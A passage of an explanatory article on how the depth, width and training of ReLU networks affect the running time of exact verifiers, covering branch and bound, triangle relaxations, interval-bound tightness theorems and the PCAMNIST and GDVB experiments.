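# How depth, width and layer types affect the running time of exact neural network verification

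## What an exact verifier does and where its time goes

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, not only on the examples in a test set. Given enough time, an exact verifier (often called a "complete verifier" in the literature) always returns either such a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific input on which the network breaks the requirement. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that an exact verifier with a time limit settles only some questions, though a longer limit lets it settle more. How many it settles depends partly on the number, width and types of the network's layers.

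Exact verifiers usually analyze feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass an input through a series of hidden layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function max(z, 0), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Hidden layer i therefore computes zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and then hᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0), where h₀ is the input. The output layer computes one more weighted sum, without a ReLU. Depth here means the number of hidden layers, and width the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Papers count layers differently. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes the input and output layers, so it describes its networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) as having 8 layers. Under the definitions used here, those networks have depth 6 and width 50, with 300 hidden neurons in total.

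The requirement is most often robustness. A network is robust at an image it classifies correctly if the correct class keeps the highest score whenever each pixel changes by at most ε, the radius. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) express this and many other requirements in a single form. They append a few layers so that the network has one output f(x), which is positive exactly when the requirement holds, and then ask whether the minimum of f over the region is above zero.

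Without the ReLUs, the verification problem would be a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve routinely. Each ReLU adds a choice between two phases, active (output equals input) and inactive (output is zero). Once every phase is fixed, the network is linear again, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

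### Bound, split, discard

Exact verifiers come in three families, which developed in different research communities. The first, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), combines a logical search with an arithmetic solver. Reluplex, an SMT verifier, looks for a counterexample with the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows some ReLU equations to be violated, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two phases only when the repairs keep failing. Planet, presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), is also an SMT verifier, but it assigns phases directly and uses a linear program to check whether a counterexample could still exist under the phases chosen so far. The second family, mixed-integer programming (MIP), is the approach of Tjeng and colleagues. It uses a general-purpose optimizer to solve the whole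 problem, with a binary variable for each undecided ReLU. The third family, branch and bound, uses a search written specifically for networks.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound, and a MIP solver runs much the same loop internally. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, initially just the original problem. For each subproblem, it computes a lower bound on f using a relaxation, a simpler problem that allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. If the lower bound is above zero, the subproblem contains no counterexample, and the verifier discards it. If the verifier finds a concrete input that makes f negative, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the subproblem in two, by fixing the phase of one ReLU or halving the range of one input, and adds both halves to the list.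 The property is proved when no subproblems remain on the list.

The loop still performs well. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, runs branch and bound on graphics cards and uses a MIP solver for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Since 2017, verifiers have mostly changed in how they compute the bounds.

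### One ReLU, encoded and relaxed

Before a verifier can relax the network, it needs intermediate bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input z of each hidden neuron, valid over the whole region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases it is stable and behaves as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning its phase (active or inactive) is undecided, and only unstable neurons need a split.

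Interval bounds are the fastest intermediate bounds to compute. The verifier takes the ranges of one layer's neurons and calculates the largest and smallest weighted sums they allow in the next layer, as if each neuron varied independently within its range. Linear bounds take longer to compute but keep some of the dependence between neurons, because they bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier values. Solving a linear program for each bound takes longer still.

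With l and u in hand, a MIP solver can represent an unstable ReLU h = max(z, 0) exactly. The standard way is the big-M encoding, which adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·δ,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

When δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force h = z. In each case, the other upper limit on h has no effect, provided that l and u are valid bounds.

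Now let δ take any value between 0 and 1. The upper limit on h is then the smaller of u·δ, which rises with δ, and z − l·(1 − δ), which falls, so h can go highest where the two are equal. That happens at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), and the result is

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers introduced for Planet. Plotted against z, the permitted values of h fill a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. For a single neuron, this is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between l and u. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so doubling both intermediate bounds quadruples the area, most of which consists of points the ReLU cannot produce. Reluplex uses a cruder relaxation that replaces the sloping upper edge with the flat bound h ≤ u.

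### An example small enough for paper

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the methods on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and one hidden layer of two neurons:

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0),  b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0),  y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y > −5. (The output is really −|x₁ + x₂|, so its true minimum is −4 and the claim holds.)

Interval bounds put both x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ between −4 and 4, so both neurons are unstable and their outputs lie between 0 and 4. This gives y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic allows a and b to be 4 at the same time, even though a reaches 4 only when both inputs are 2 and b only when both are −2.

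With the same l = −4 and u = 4, the triangle relaxation gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which completes the proof without any splits. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this bound, which must be a mistake, since x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives y = −4.) The relaxation is still inexact in the middle of the region. Where x₁ + x₂ = 0, it allows both neurons to output 2, although both actually output 0. This error doesn't affect the bound in this example because it never makes y lower than the true minimum.

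Suppose the verifier had only the looser bound of −8. It could then split on the phase of a. If a is inactive, then a = 0 and y = −b ≥ −4, so the verifier discards that half. If a is active, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the result depends on whether the verifier recomputes the bounds of b. If it does, the input of b is at most 0, so b = 0 and y = −a ≥ −4, and the search ends after one split. If it keeps the old range for b, the bound in this half stays at −8 and the search continues.

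### Number of subproblems times cost of each

In the example, as in most timing experiments in this field, running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time each one takes. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, remark that the number of subproblems alone is often a good proxy for total running time, but they also designed their verifier to account for the expected time of each split, because those times can differ considerably. Computing bounds on the original, unsplit problem counts as the first subproblem, and on easy problems it can take nearly all the running time. For one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, the solver explored fewer than two search nodes on average, and almost all the time went into computing bounds.

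Verifier designers trade the number of subproblems against the time spent on each. Ferrari and colleagues used relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly, which made each bounding step slower but cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude. Bunel and colleagues found that the better choice varied between benchmarks. On the ACAS Xu networks, a method that recomputed all intermediate bounds by linear programming spent about a thousand times longer on each subproblem than Planet did, but solved far more properties. On convolutional digit classifiers, the same method could not solve even the easy properties in the time allowed, and a method with rough bounds that were quick to compute did much better. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that skips subproblems along each path of the search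 because computing bounds for every one takes so long. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the α,β-CROWN team's entry added a step that tightens intermediate bounds during the search so that fewer subproblems arise.

Architecture can change either factor. An added neuron that is stable from the start requires no split, while an added unstable one can, in the worst case, double the number of subproblems. Looser intermediate bounds also raise this number, because they make more neurons unstable and enlarge the triangle relaxation of every neuron that was already unstable. Depth matters because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next.

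Larger networks also make each subproblem slower to solve. Every neuron adds variables and inequalities to a linear program, and the solving time can grow faster than the number of neurons. In experiments by Bunel and colleagues on two digit classifiers of the same layout, four times as many ReLUs made a single linear program more than ten times slower. For linear bounds, one can estimate the time by counting multiplications. In a network with about w inputs and L fully connected hidden layers of w neurons each, the verifier bounds all the neurons of one layer by multiplying back to the input through every earlier weight matrix, which takes about w³ multiplications per matrix. Doing this for every layer takes on the order of L²w³ multiplications, so a subproblem takes about four times as long when the depth doubles and about eight times as long when the width doubles.

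That comparison is biased against width, since doubling either depth or width also doubles the number of neurons. If the number of neurons n = L·w stays fixed, the count becomes n²w, so a wide, shallow network still needs more computation per subproblem. Running time may not follow the count, because a graphics card can process the entries of a matrix in parallel but must process the layers in order. Verifiers also avoid some of the work. For instance, Ferrari and colleagues recompute intermediate bounds only for layers after the one they have just split. Even so, if a deep network takes longer than a wide one with the same number of neurons, the number of subproblems is the more likely cause.

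### Why seconds do not carry over from paper to paper

Plotting running times from different papers against depth would mean very little, because the papers used different hardware and time limits. Bunel and colleagues used one core of a desktop processor, with a limit of one or two hours per property. Tjeng and colleagues used eight processors and a twenty-minute limit, and Ferrari and colleagues used a graphics card. Software can differ even within one paper. Bunel and colleagues warn that Reluplex and Planet ran on a different, possibly slower, linear programming solver than their own methods.

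Time limits also distort averages. Two methods that both hit the limit are recorded with the same time, even if one would have finished much sooner. Ferrari and colleagues found that a better rule for choosing splits reduced the number of subproblems by one to two orders of magnitude but lowered average times by only 12% and 21% on their two test networks. They attribute the smaller reduction in time to timeouts.

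The perturbation radius affects running time as much as the hardware does. A larger radius widens every intermediate bound and makes more neurons unstable, so a network that is easy to verify at one radius can be impractical to verify at another. At a large enough radius, running time falls again because the property is plainly false and a counterexample is easy to find. Bunel and colleagues found that the hardest properties to decide are those that are only just true or only just false.

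Training may be the most serious confounder, because a description of the architecture doesn't include it. Tjeng and colleagues timed verification of two digit classifiers with identical layers (4,804 ReLUs each) at the same perturbation radius. One, trained to keep a provable bound on its worst-case error small, had about 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds on average. The other, trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it), had about 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs but only about 312 unstable ones, and its average time was between those two.

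The annual competition removes part of this problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, teams in 2026 chose among three Amazon machines of equal cost, and the organizers measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjusted the time limits for it. But whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, and a tool earns the same points for any correct answer within the limit, so the scores don't measure speed either. The safest evidence about architecture is the ratio between the running times of two networks that one group tested with the same verifier, machine, radius and training recipe. Even that ratio is too small when verification of the slower network reaches the time limit.

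## How bound errors multiply from layer to layer

Loose bounds in one hidden layer loosen the bounds in the next, and each further layer adds its own error. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for how fast interval bounds loosen from layer to layer. These formulas are the clearest reason to expect depth to increase running time more than width does, though they describe a simpler situation than exact verification.

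### Absolute values taken too early

Mao and colleagues first remove the ReLUs and the added constants. What remains is a linear network f(x) = Wₖ⋯W₁x, where k, the number of weight matrices, is one more than the depth. Each input value can move by up to ε from its centre. Half the width of each output's true range is then

true output radius = |Wₖ⋯W₁| ε,

where the bars replace every entry of a matrix with its absolute value, and ε stands for a column with the same number in every position. Interval bounds handle one matrix at a time, so they give

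interval output radius = |Wₖ|⋯|W₁| ε.

The two ranges have the same centre and differ only in whether the absolute values come after the multiplication or before it. Suppose an input reaches an output along two paths, one that multiplies it by 3 and another that multiplies it by −2. The combined effect is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output moves by at most ε. Interval bounds add 3 and 2 and allow the output to move by 5ε, because the calculation treats the two paths as if they started from independent inputs.

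Tightness is the true radius divided by the interval radius, which is 1/5 here. A tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact, and a tightness near 0 means they are very loose. Multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant changes both radii by the same factor, so it leaves the tightness unchanged.

### Random weights

The theorem about width and depth applies to a network before training. It assumes that every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and that all weights in the same matrix have the same variance.

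Take two weight matrices with one hidden layer of d neurons between them. Each input reaches each output along d paths. Interval bounds add up the absolute sizes of the paths, and that total grows in proportion to d. The true effect is a sum of terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size grows only like √d. The expected tightness, meaning the ratio of the two expected radii, is

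τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large d this is about 1.25/√d. A hidden layer of 500 neurons gives 0.056, so the interval range is about 18 times too wide.

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues prove that the expected tightness is at most τ(d_min)^⌊k/2⌋, where d_min is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and the brackets mean rounding down. Their proof groups the matrices in pairs, counts one factor of τ for each pair, and ignores any further loss between pairs, so the real loss is worse than this limit implies. Under the same assumptions, one can count the loss at every hidden layer, because a random Gaussian matrix stretches a vector by an amount that doesn't depend on the vector's direction. With L hidden layers of equal width d, the expected tightness is exactly τ(d)^L.

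Tightness therefore falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In untrained variants of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network popular in this research, Mao and colleagues measured both patterns with and without ReLUs. Choosing a different variance for the weights doesn't improve tightness, since it rescales both radii.

### The same 64 neurons in different shapes

For a fixed number of neurons, the bounds lose more precision at each layer of a wide network, but a deep network has more layers. The following invented example, which is not from Mao and colleagues, compares the two effects.

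A Hadamard matrix H is an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. If H is also symmetric, then H·H = nI, where I is the identity matrix, so applying H twice multiplies every value by n. In a linear network with L hidden layers of width n, all with weights H, and an output layer that copies the last hidden layer, an input radius of ε gives a true output radius of n^(L/2)·ε when L is even. Interval bounds replace H with a matrix of ones, which multiplies the radius by n at every layer and gives n^L·ε. The tightness, which is the true radius divided by the computed one, is therefore n^(−L/2).

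The table applies this to a budget of 64 hidden neurons. The last column gives the expected tightness for random Gaussian weights, computed as τ(d)^L.

| Width | Depth | Tightness, Hadamard weights | Expected tightness, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 1/32 | about 1/21 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/256 | about 1/110 |
| 8 | 8 | 1/4,096 | about 1/860 |
| 4 | 16 | 1/65,536 | about 1/4,800 |

The wide network loses a factor of √32, or about 5.7, at each layer, and the network of width 8 loses only about 2.8. But the first pays twice and the second eight times, and the number of payments matters more. The trend stops at very small widths: with Hadamard weights, width 2 and depth 32 give the same 1/65,536 as width 4 and depth 16. (The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the Hadamard networks have as many inputs as neurons per layer.)

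Suppose the first layer of a width-2 network enlarges a square of possible inputs and rotates it by 45 degrees. Interval bounds enclose the rotated square in an upright box with twice its area. The second layer would turn the square upright again, but the verifier has to rotate the whole box instead and enclose the result in an even larger one. This is called the wrapping effect, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as the reason interval boxes become conservative as depth increases.

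### A neuron that only looks unstable

The same 2 × 2 matrix shows how a loose range turns into extra work for an exact verifier. Let two inputs have centre 1.5 and ε = 1, so that each lies between 0.5 and 2.5. This time the network has ReLUs, along with constants that keep the first hidden layer active:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0),  h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂ + 2, 0),

z₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 2,  z₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 2.

Here z₁ and z₂ are the inputs to the two neurons of the second hidden layer. In the first layer, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and x₁ − x₂ + 2 lies between 0 and 4, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. That makes z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = 2x₂. Both have a true range of [1, 5], centred on 3, so the second-layer neurons are always active.

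Interval bounds depend only on the ranges of h₁, which is in [1, 5], and h₂, which is in [0, 4]. They put both z₁ and z₂ in [−1, 7]. The tightness is 1/2, as the formula predicts, and in this case the extra width makes the intervals include zero. A verifier relying on these bounds classifies both neurons as unstable, although no input in the region can make either one inactive.

The verifier then replaces two exact linear functions with two triangle relaxations. At z₁ = 1, where the neuron's output is 1, the triangle allows any value up to 1.75. If the verifier later splits on this neuron, one of the two subproblems contains no inputs, but the verifier must still prove that before discarding the subproblem.

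Errors in the final bound add up over neurons. Bunel and colleagues use a fast lower bound from Wong and Kolter (2018) that includes a penalty for each unstable neuron whose weight in the bound has the harmful sign. The penalty is the size of that weight times −l·u/(u − l), the height of the triangle at z = 0. A neuron with range [1, 5] carries no penalty, but overestimating its range as [−1, 7] gives a height of 7/8. Overestimated ranges therefore add penalties for neurons that are actually stable and increase the penalties for those that are unstable. This weakens the bound on f, which leads to more splits.

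### What linear bounds recover

Linear bounds are exact in this example. Both first-layer ReLUs are stable, so a verifier can write z₁ in terms of the inputs without losing precision, which gives z₁ = 2x₁ and the range [1, 5]. Linear bounds are also exact for the linear networks in the theorem, at any depth, provided the verifier carries the expressions all the way back to the input, and errors begin when a network has unstable ReLUs.

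Removing the constants 2 and −2 from the network creates one. The first layer's second neuron now has input x₁ − x₂, with range [−2, 2], so it is genuinely unstable. Consider z₂ = h₁ − h₂. Its true range is still [1, 5]. Interval bounds give [−1, 5], another false instability. The triangle relaxation gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, and substituting that yields

z₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1 ≥ 0.

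The lower limit is 0, whereas the true lower limit is 1 and interval bounds give −1. A limit of 0 is just enough to classify the neuron as active. The error of 1 equals the height at zero of the triangle over [−2, 2], and a linear program that uses the same triangle gives no tighter bound. With slightly different numbers, the neuron would look unstable, and its own triangle would add further error to the next layer.

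Linear bounds and linear programs slow the loss considerably, but some of it still passes from layer to layer. In Planet, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, the verifier uses the triangles of all earlier layers to compute ranges for the next layer, and those ranges set the size of that layer's triangles. Errors at the start of the network therefore reach the end even if the solver finds the exact optimum every time. How fast the errors grow depends on how many neurons are unstable and where they are in the network, so no theorem as simple as the one for interval bounds describes it.

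α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to make them as tight as possible. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, show that its linear functions are already the best available for a given box of neuron inputs, and that its loss comes from the box. The functions have to be valid for every point in the box, including combinations of inputs that the network can't produce together. They propose keeping more of the true shape of the set of possible inputs, which raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods on five image classifiers. These gains show that the loss was still large in 2026, but they are for perturbations limited by their Euclidean length. A box fits such a set especially badly (the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface),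 so the gains could be much smaller when the limit applies to each pixel.

Current tools use the tighter, slower bounds sparingly. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes interval bounds as often useless on deep networks and ranks two linear methods, DeepPoly and α-CROWN, as more precise. DeepPoly substitutes linear bounds backwards in a single pass, while α-CROWN is slower and gives tighter bounds. The tool in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) runs interval bounds through the whole network, then applies linear bounds only to the neurons that still look unstable. Users can skip the second pass to save time, but the bounds are then less precise. In deeper networks, the first pass is likely to leave more neurons for the second.

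### Rebuilding the bounds after a split

After a split, a verifier can recompute the intermediate bounds or save time by keeping the old ones, which remain valid but are wider than necessary. For example, the method in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* can run its slowest bounding step once on the original problem and reuse the result in every subproblem. If errors multiply with depth, reusing old bounds should loosen the final bounds most in deep networks.

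A plot by Bunel and colleagues (2020) supports this. They started with a region of inputs around the point where the network's output is lowest, shrank it repeatedly, and computed a lower bound on the output each time. In one version they changed only the input limits and kept the rest of the relaxation, while in the other they recomputed all the intermediate bounds and rebuilt every triangle. Rebuilding gave better lower bounds on both networks in the plot, and the advantage was larger on the deeper one, an ACAS Xu network of depth 6. The shallower network, CollisionDetection, predicts whether two vehicles will collide and has hidden layers of 40 and 19 neurons with max-pooling in between.

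Their timings are consistent with the plot. The method that outperformed Planet on the ACAS Xu networks uses the same relaxation and kind of split as Planet, but rebuilds all the bounds. On CollisionDetection, it was much slower than its competitors, most of which settled every property in about ten seconds.

Two architectures are weak evidence for a rule about depth, especially since they also differ in task, width and layer types. The mechanism is still plausible, and α,β-CROWN's 2025 entry also tightened bounds during the search.

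Bunel and colleagues point out that halving the range of an input can tighten the bounds of every layer, starting with the first, while fixing the phase of a ReLU tightens the bounds of later layers but may do little for earlier ones. Splitting on a ReLU in a late layer of a deep network therefore leaves much of the accumulated error in place.

### What survives ReLUs and training

The theorem concerns interval bounds, linear networks and random weights, and each of these limits its use.

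The linear assumption matters least. When the perturbation is tiny, no ReLU changes phase, so a ReLU network behaves like a linear network without its inactive neurons. Mao and colleagues define local tightness for this case. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, each neuron in an untrained network with one hidden layer is inactive half the time, which roughly halves the effective width and raises tightness by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.414. Their simulations gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. For a small trained digit classifier, they also compared local tightness with exact values computed by mixed-integer programming. The error was below 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. However, these checks concern the width of interval ranges. Local tightness excludes unstable neurons by definition, so it can't measure the error that triangle relaxations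 add.

The training method matters much more. Mao and colleagues measured tightness in four-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, after five kinds of training. In the table, neither PGD, which is adversarial training, nor COLT, which trains for provable robustness, uses interval bounds. IBP-R adds an interval-based term with a small weight, SABR computes interval bounds over small parts of the permitted region, and IBP computes them over the whole region. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

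| Training, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |

Interval ranges are about a thousand times too wide in the adversarially trained network and about 1.25 times too wide in the one trained on full interval bounds. That difference is nearly as large as the one between τ(32)² and τ(8)⁸ multiplied by twenty, even though the two networks have the same shape.

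High tightness restricts the weights. In a linear network with two matrices, interval bounds are exact only if all the paths between any given input and output have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that if the bounds are exact and the product of the matrices is d × d with no zero entries, the signs of one row and one column of the product determine all its other signs. For d = 10, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. This helps explain why accuracy falls steadily down the table.

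IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy in the table with a tightness of only 0.033, so the tightest network is not the easiest to certify. An exact verifier uses tighter bounds than intervals and can split the problem into cases when those bounds fail, so it can often prove robustness where interval bounds alone would be far too loose.

### More width helped, more depth did not

Mao and colleagues also varied the width and depth of networks trained with interval bounds. As they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, interval-certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, with diminishing returns, while tightness gradually fell. When they increased the depth of convolutional networks from 3 to 13 layers, this accuracy rose up to 7 layers and then dropped.

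In the depth experiment, tightness fell up to 7 layers and then rose again, a pattern that the theorem for random weights would not predict. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularization, in which training forces the weights of a very deep network into patterns that keep interval bounds usable, but the network fits the data less well. In trained networks, greater depth can therefore lower accuracy instead of loosening the bounds.

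They confirmed the benefit of width on test images, using the exact verifier of Ferrari and colleagues with a limit of 1,000 seconds. They compared CNN7 at its standard width with versions two or four times as wide, on digit images, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a larger set of photographs). Certified accuracy rose in ten of eleven comparisons, by between 0.09 and 1.16 percentage points. The exception was IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although the paper's text describes an improvement in every setting.

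The effect was much larger in a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers. Increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, even though tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 85.70% to 90.31%, so part of the gain came from a better classifier.

These figures show that a designer who wants certifiable networks and trains with interval bounds should use extra neurons to widen the network once it has about seven layers. Because none of the figures is a running time, they don't show whether a verifier finishes sooner on a wide network than on a deep one with the same number of neurons.

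### Hard at either extreme

Verification is NP-hard in the worst case for both shallow, wide networks and deep, narrow ones. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, if the layer can be arbitrarily wide. For deep networks with a single input that can take any value in [0, 1], Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that verification takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 4, with widths 2 and 3 still open. If the input must come from a certain discrete set of encoded values, the problem is NP-complete at width 3, and only width 2 is open. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification is also NP-complete at width 4 for convex regions of four inputs.

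Depth does look worse than width when the number of inputs is small and fixed. Checking every linear piece of a network takes time of roughly n^(L·d) for width n, depth L and d inputs, so depth is in the exponent and width only in the base. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this running time is essentially the best possible in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. With hundreds of pixels as inputs, though, n^(L·d) is usually far greater than the number of possible combinations of ReLU phases, and the formula no longer separates deep networks from wide ones.

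## Two experiments that change one dimension at a time

Worst-case theory does not establish whether depth or width affects running time more for networks with hundreds of inputs, so this has to be measured. In 2017 and 2020, two groups changed one dimension of small digit classifiers, kept the rest the same, and timed a verifier on each version. Only the 2020 experiment kept the total number of neurons fixed while adding layers, which largely determines what each experiment can show about depth.

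### Odd or even, from ten numbers

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) introduced a set of problems called PCAMNIST to find out which features of a network make it slow to verify. The networks predict whether a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection is odd or even. Principal component analysis turns each image into a list of numbers, starting with those that capture the most variation between images, and a network receives only the first few numbers instead of the pixels.

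The verifier has to decide whether any permitted input makes the "odd" score exceed the "even" score by more than a chosen amount. Changing that amount changes the margin, which is how far the minimum of f lies above zero (if the property is true) or below it (if it is false). The base problem has 10 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 25 neurons and a margin of 1,000, so the property is true. Every other problem differs from it in one respect. The number of inputs varies from 5 to 784 and the margin from −10,000 to 10,000. The other two sweeps change the shape of the network:

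| Sweep | Depth × width | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4×10, 4×15, 4×25, 4×50, 4×100 | 40, 60, 100, 200, 400 | 95.8 to 96.1 |
| Depth | 2×25, 3×25, 4×25, 5×25, 6×25, 7×25 | 50, 75, 100, 125, 150, 175 | 95.2 to 96.1 |

Accuracy barely changes, so the larger networks are not slower to verify because they are better or worse classifiers.

The solvers included Reluplex, Planet, several branch-and-bound methods that Bunel and colleagues wrote, and a mixed-integer program that uses Planet's bounds. Each had two hours and 20 GB of memory per problem. The extended 2020 study added BaBSR, which quickly estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound and uses those estimates to choose which one to split.

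### A depth curve without an explanation

The curves had similar shapes for almost all the solvers, which Bunel and colleagues take as a sign that hard properties are inherently hard, rather than hard for one method. The mixed-integer solver behaved erratically, perhaps because the commercial optimizer it uses changes strategy with problem size. Adding inputs made the problems harder, and so did adding width. Bunel and colleagues call the effect of width unsurprising, since wider networks have more non-linearities.

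They also plotted running time against depth, but neither version of the paper discusses that curve. In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) say the experiment showed that performance also varied with the number of layers.

The explanation for width applies just as well to depth, because each extra layer of 25 neurons adds 25 ReLUs. Both curves would rise even if running time depended only on the number of ReLUs, so the rise isn't evidence that the arrangement of the neurons matters. Bunel and colleagues make a better argument for depth elsewhere in the same paper. On the ACAS Xu networks, a mixed-integer solver was much slower with interval bounds than with Planet's tighter bounds, and they connect this to the greater importance of bound quality in deeper networks.

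Timeouts also limit the evidence. In the 2017 tests, no method solved more than half of the PCAMNIST problems, so the sweeps provide the least data on the largest networks, where a difference between depth and width should be easiest to see.

### Why the neuron budget has to stay fixed

The two sweeps cover different ranges of network size, so comparing the ends of their running-time curves can be misleading. The base PCAMNIST network has 100 hidden neurons, the deepest has 175 and the widest has 400. Suppose running time doubles with every 15 neurons added by deepening a network, but with every 30 added by widening it. The deepest network, with 75 more neurons than the base, would then take 2⁵ = 32 times as long, and the widest, with 300 more, would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long. Width would look like the bigger problem, even though depth adds more running time per neuron under this rule.

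Fixing the total number of hidden neurons avoids this. The experimenter arranges the same number of neurons in a few wide layers or many narrow ones. Holding neurons constant makes sense because networks with the same number of ReLUs have the same number of phase combinations to search in the worst case. Fixing the number of weights wouldn't guarantee this. Fixing the number of unstable neurons would reflect the size of the actual search more closely, but depth is supposed to slow verification partly by making more neurons look unstable, so fixing that number would remove some of the effect under study.

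Because the budget fixes the total number of neurons, doubling the number of layers halves their width. The experiment can show whether 256 neurons are harder to verify when stacked than when placed side by side. Adding layers at constant width would require more neurons, so the experiment doesn't measure that effect.

PCAMNIST does contain a few networks that differ in depth but have similar numbers of neurons. The network with 2 layers of 25 has 50 neurons, between the 40 and 60 of the two narrowest four-layer networks. The network with 7 layers of 25 has 175, close to the 200 of the one with 4 layers of 50. But each was trained only once. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the amount of robustness a verifier can certify varies extremely when only the random seed used in training changes, so one network on each side of a comparison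 is too few.

Bunel and colleagues advise care in generalizing from "only 27 networks". Their table of accuracies contains just 15 different trained networks, because changing the margin changes the property being verified, not the network.

Using a constant margin may also skew the comparison, because the margin's relative size depends on how much a network's output varies over the region. A margin of 1,000 is large if the output varies by 2,000 and tiny if it varies by a million. Bunel and colleagues mention no rescaling that would keep outputs comparable between shapes. If wider or deeper networks produced larger outputs, part of their extra running time would come from the relatively smaller margin.

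### 256 neurons in one, two or four layers

To design GDVB, a program that generates test problems for verifiers, Xu and colleagues needed to know which features of a problem were worth varying. So they changed one feature at a time in MNIST classifiers with robustness properties. Two of these trials used Planet and fully connected ReLU networks.

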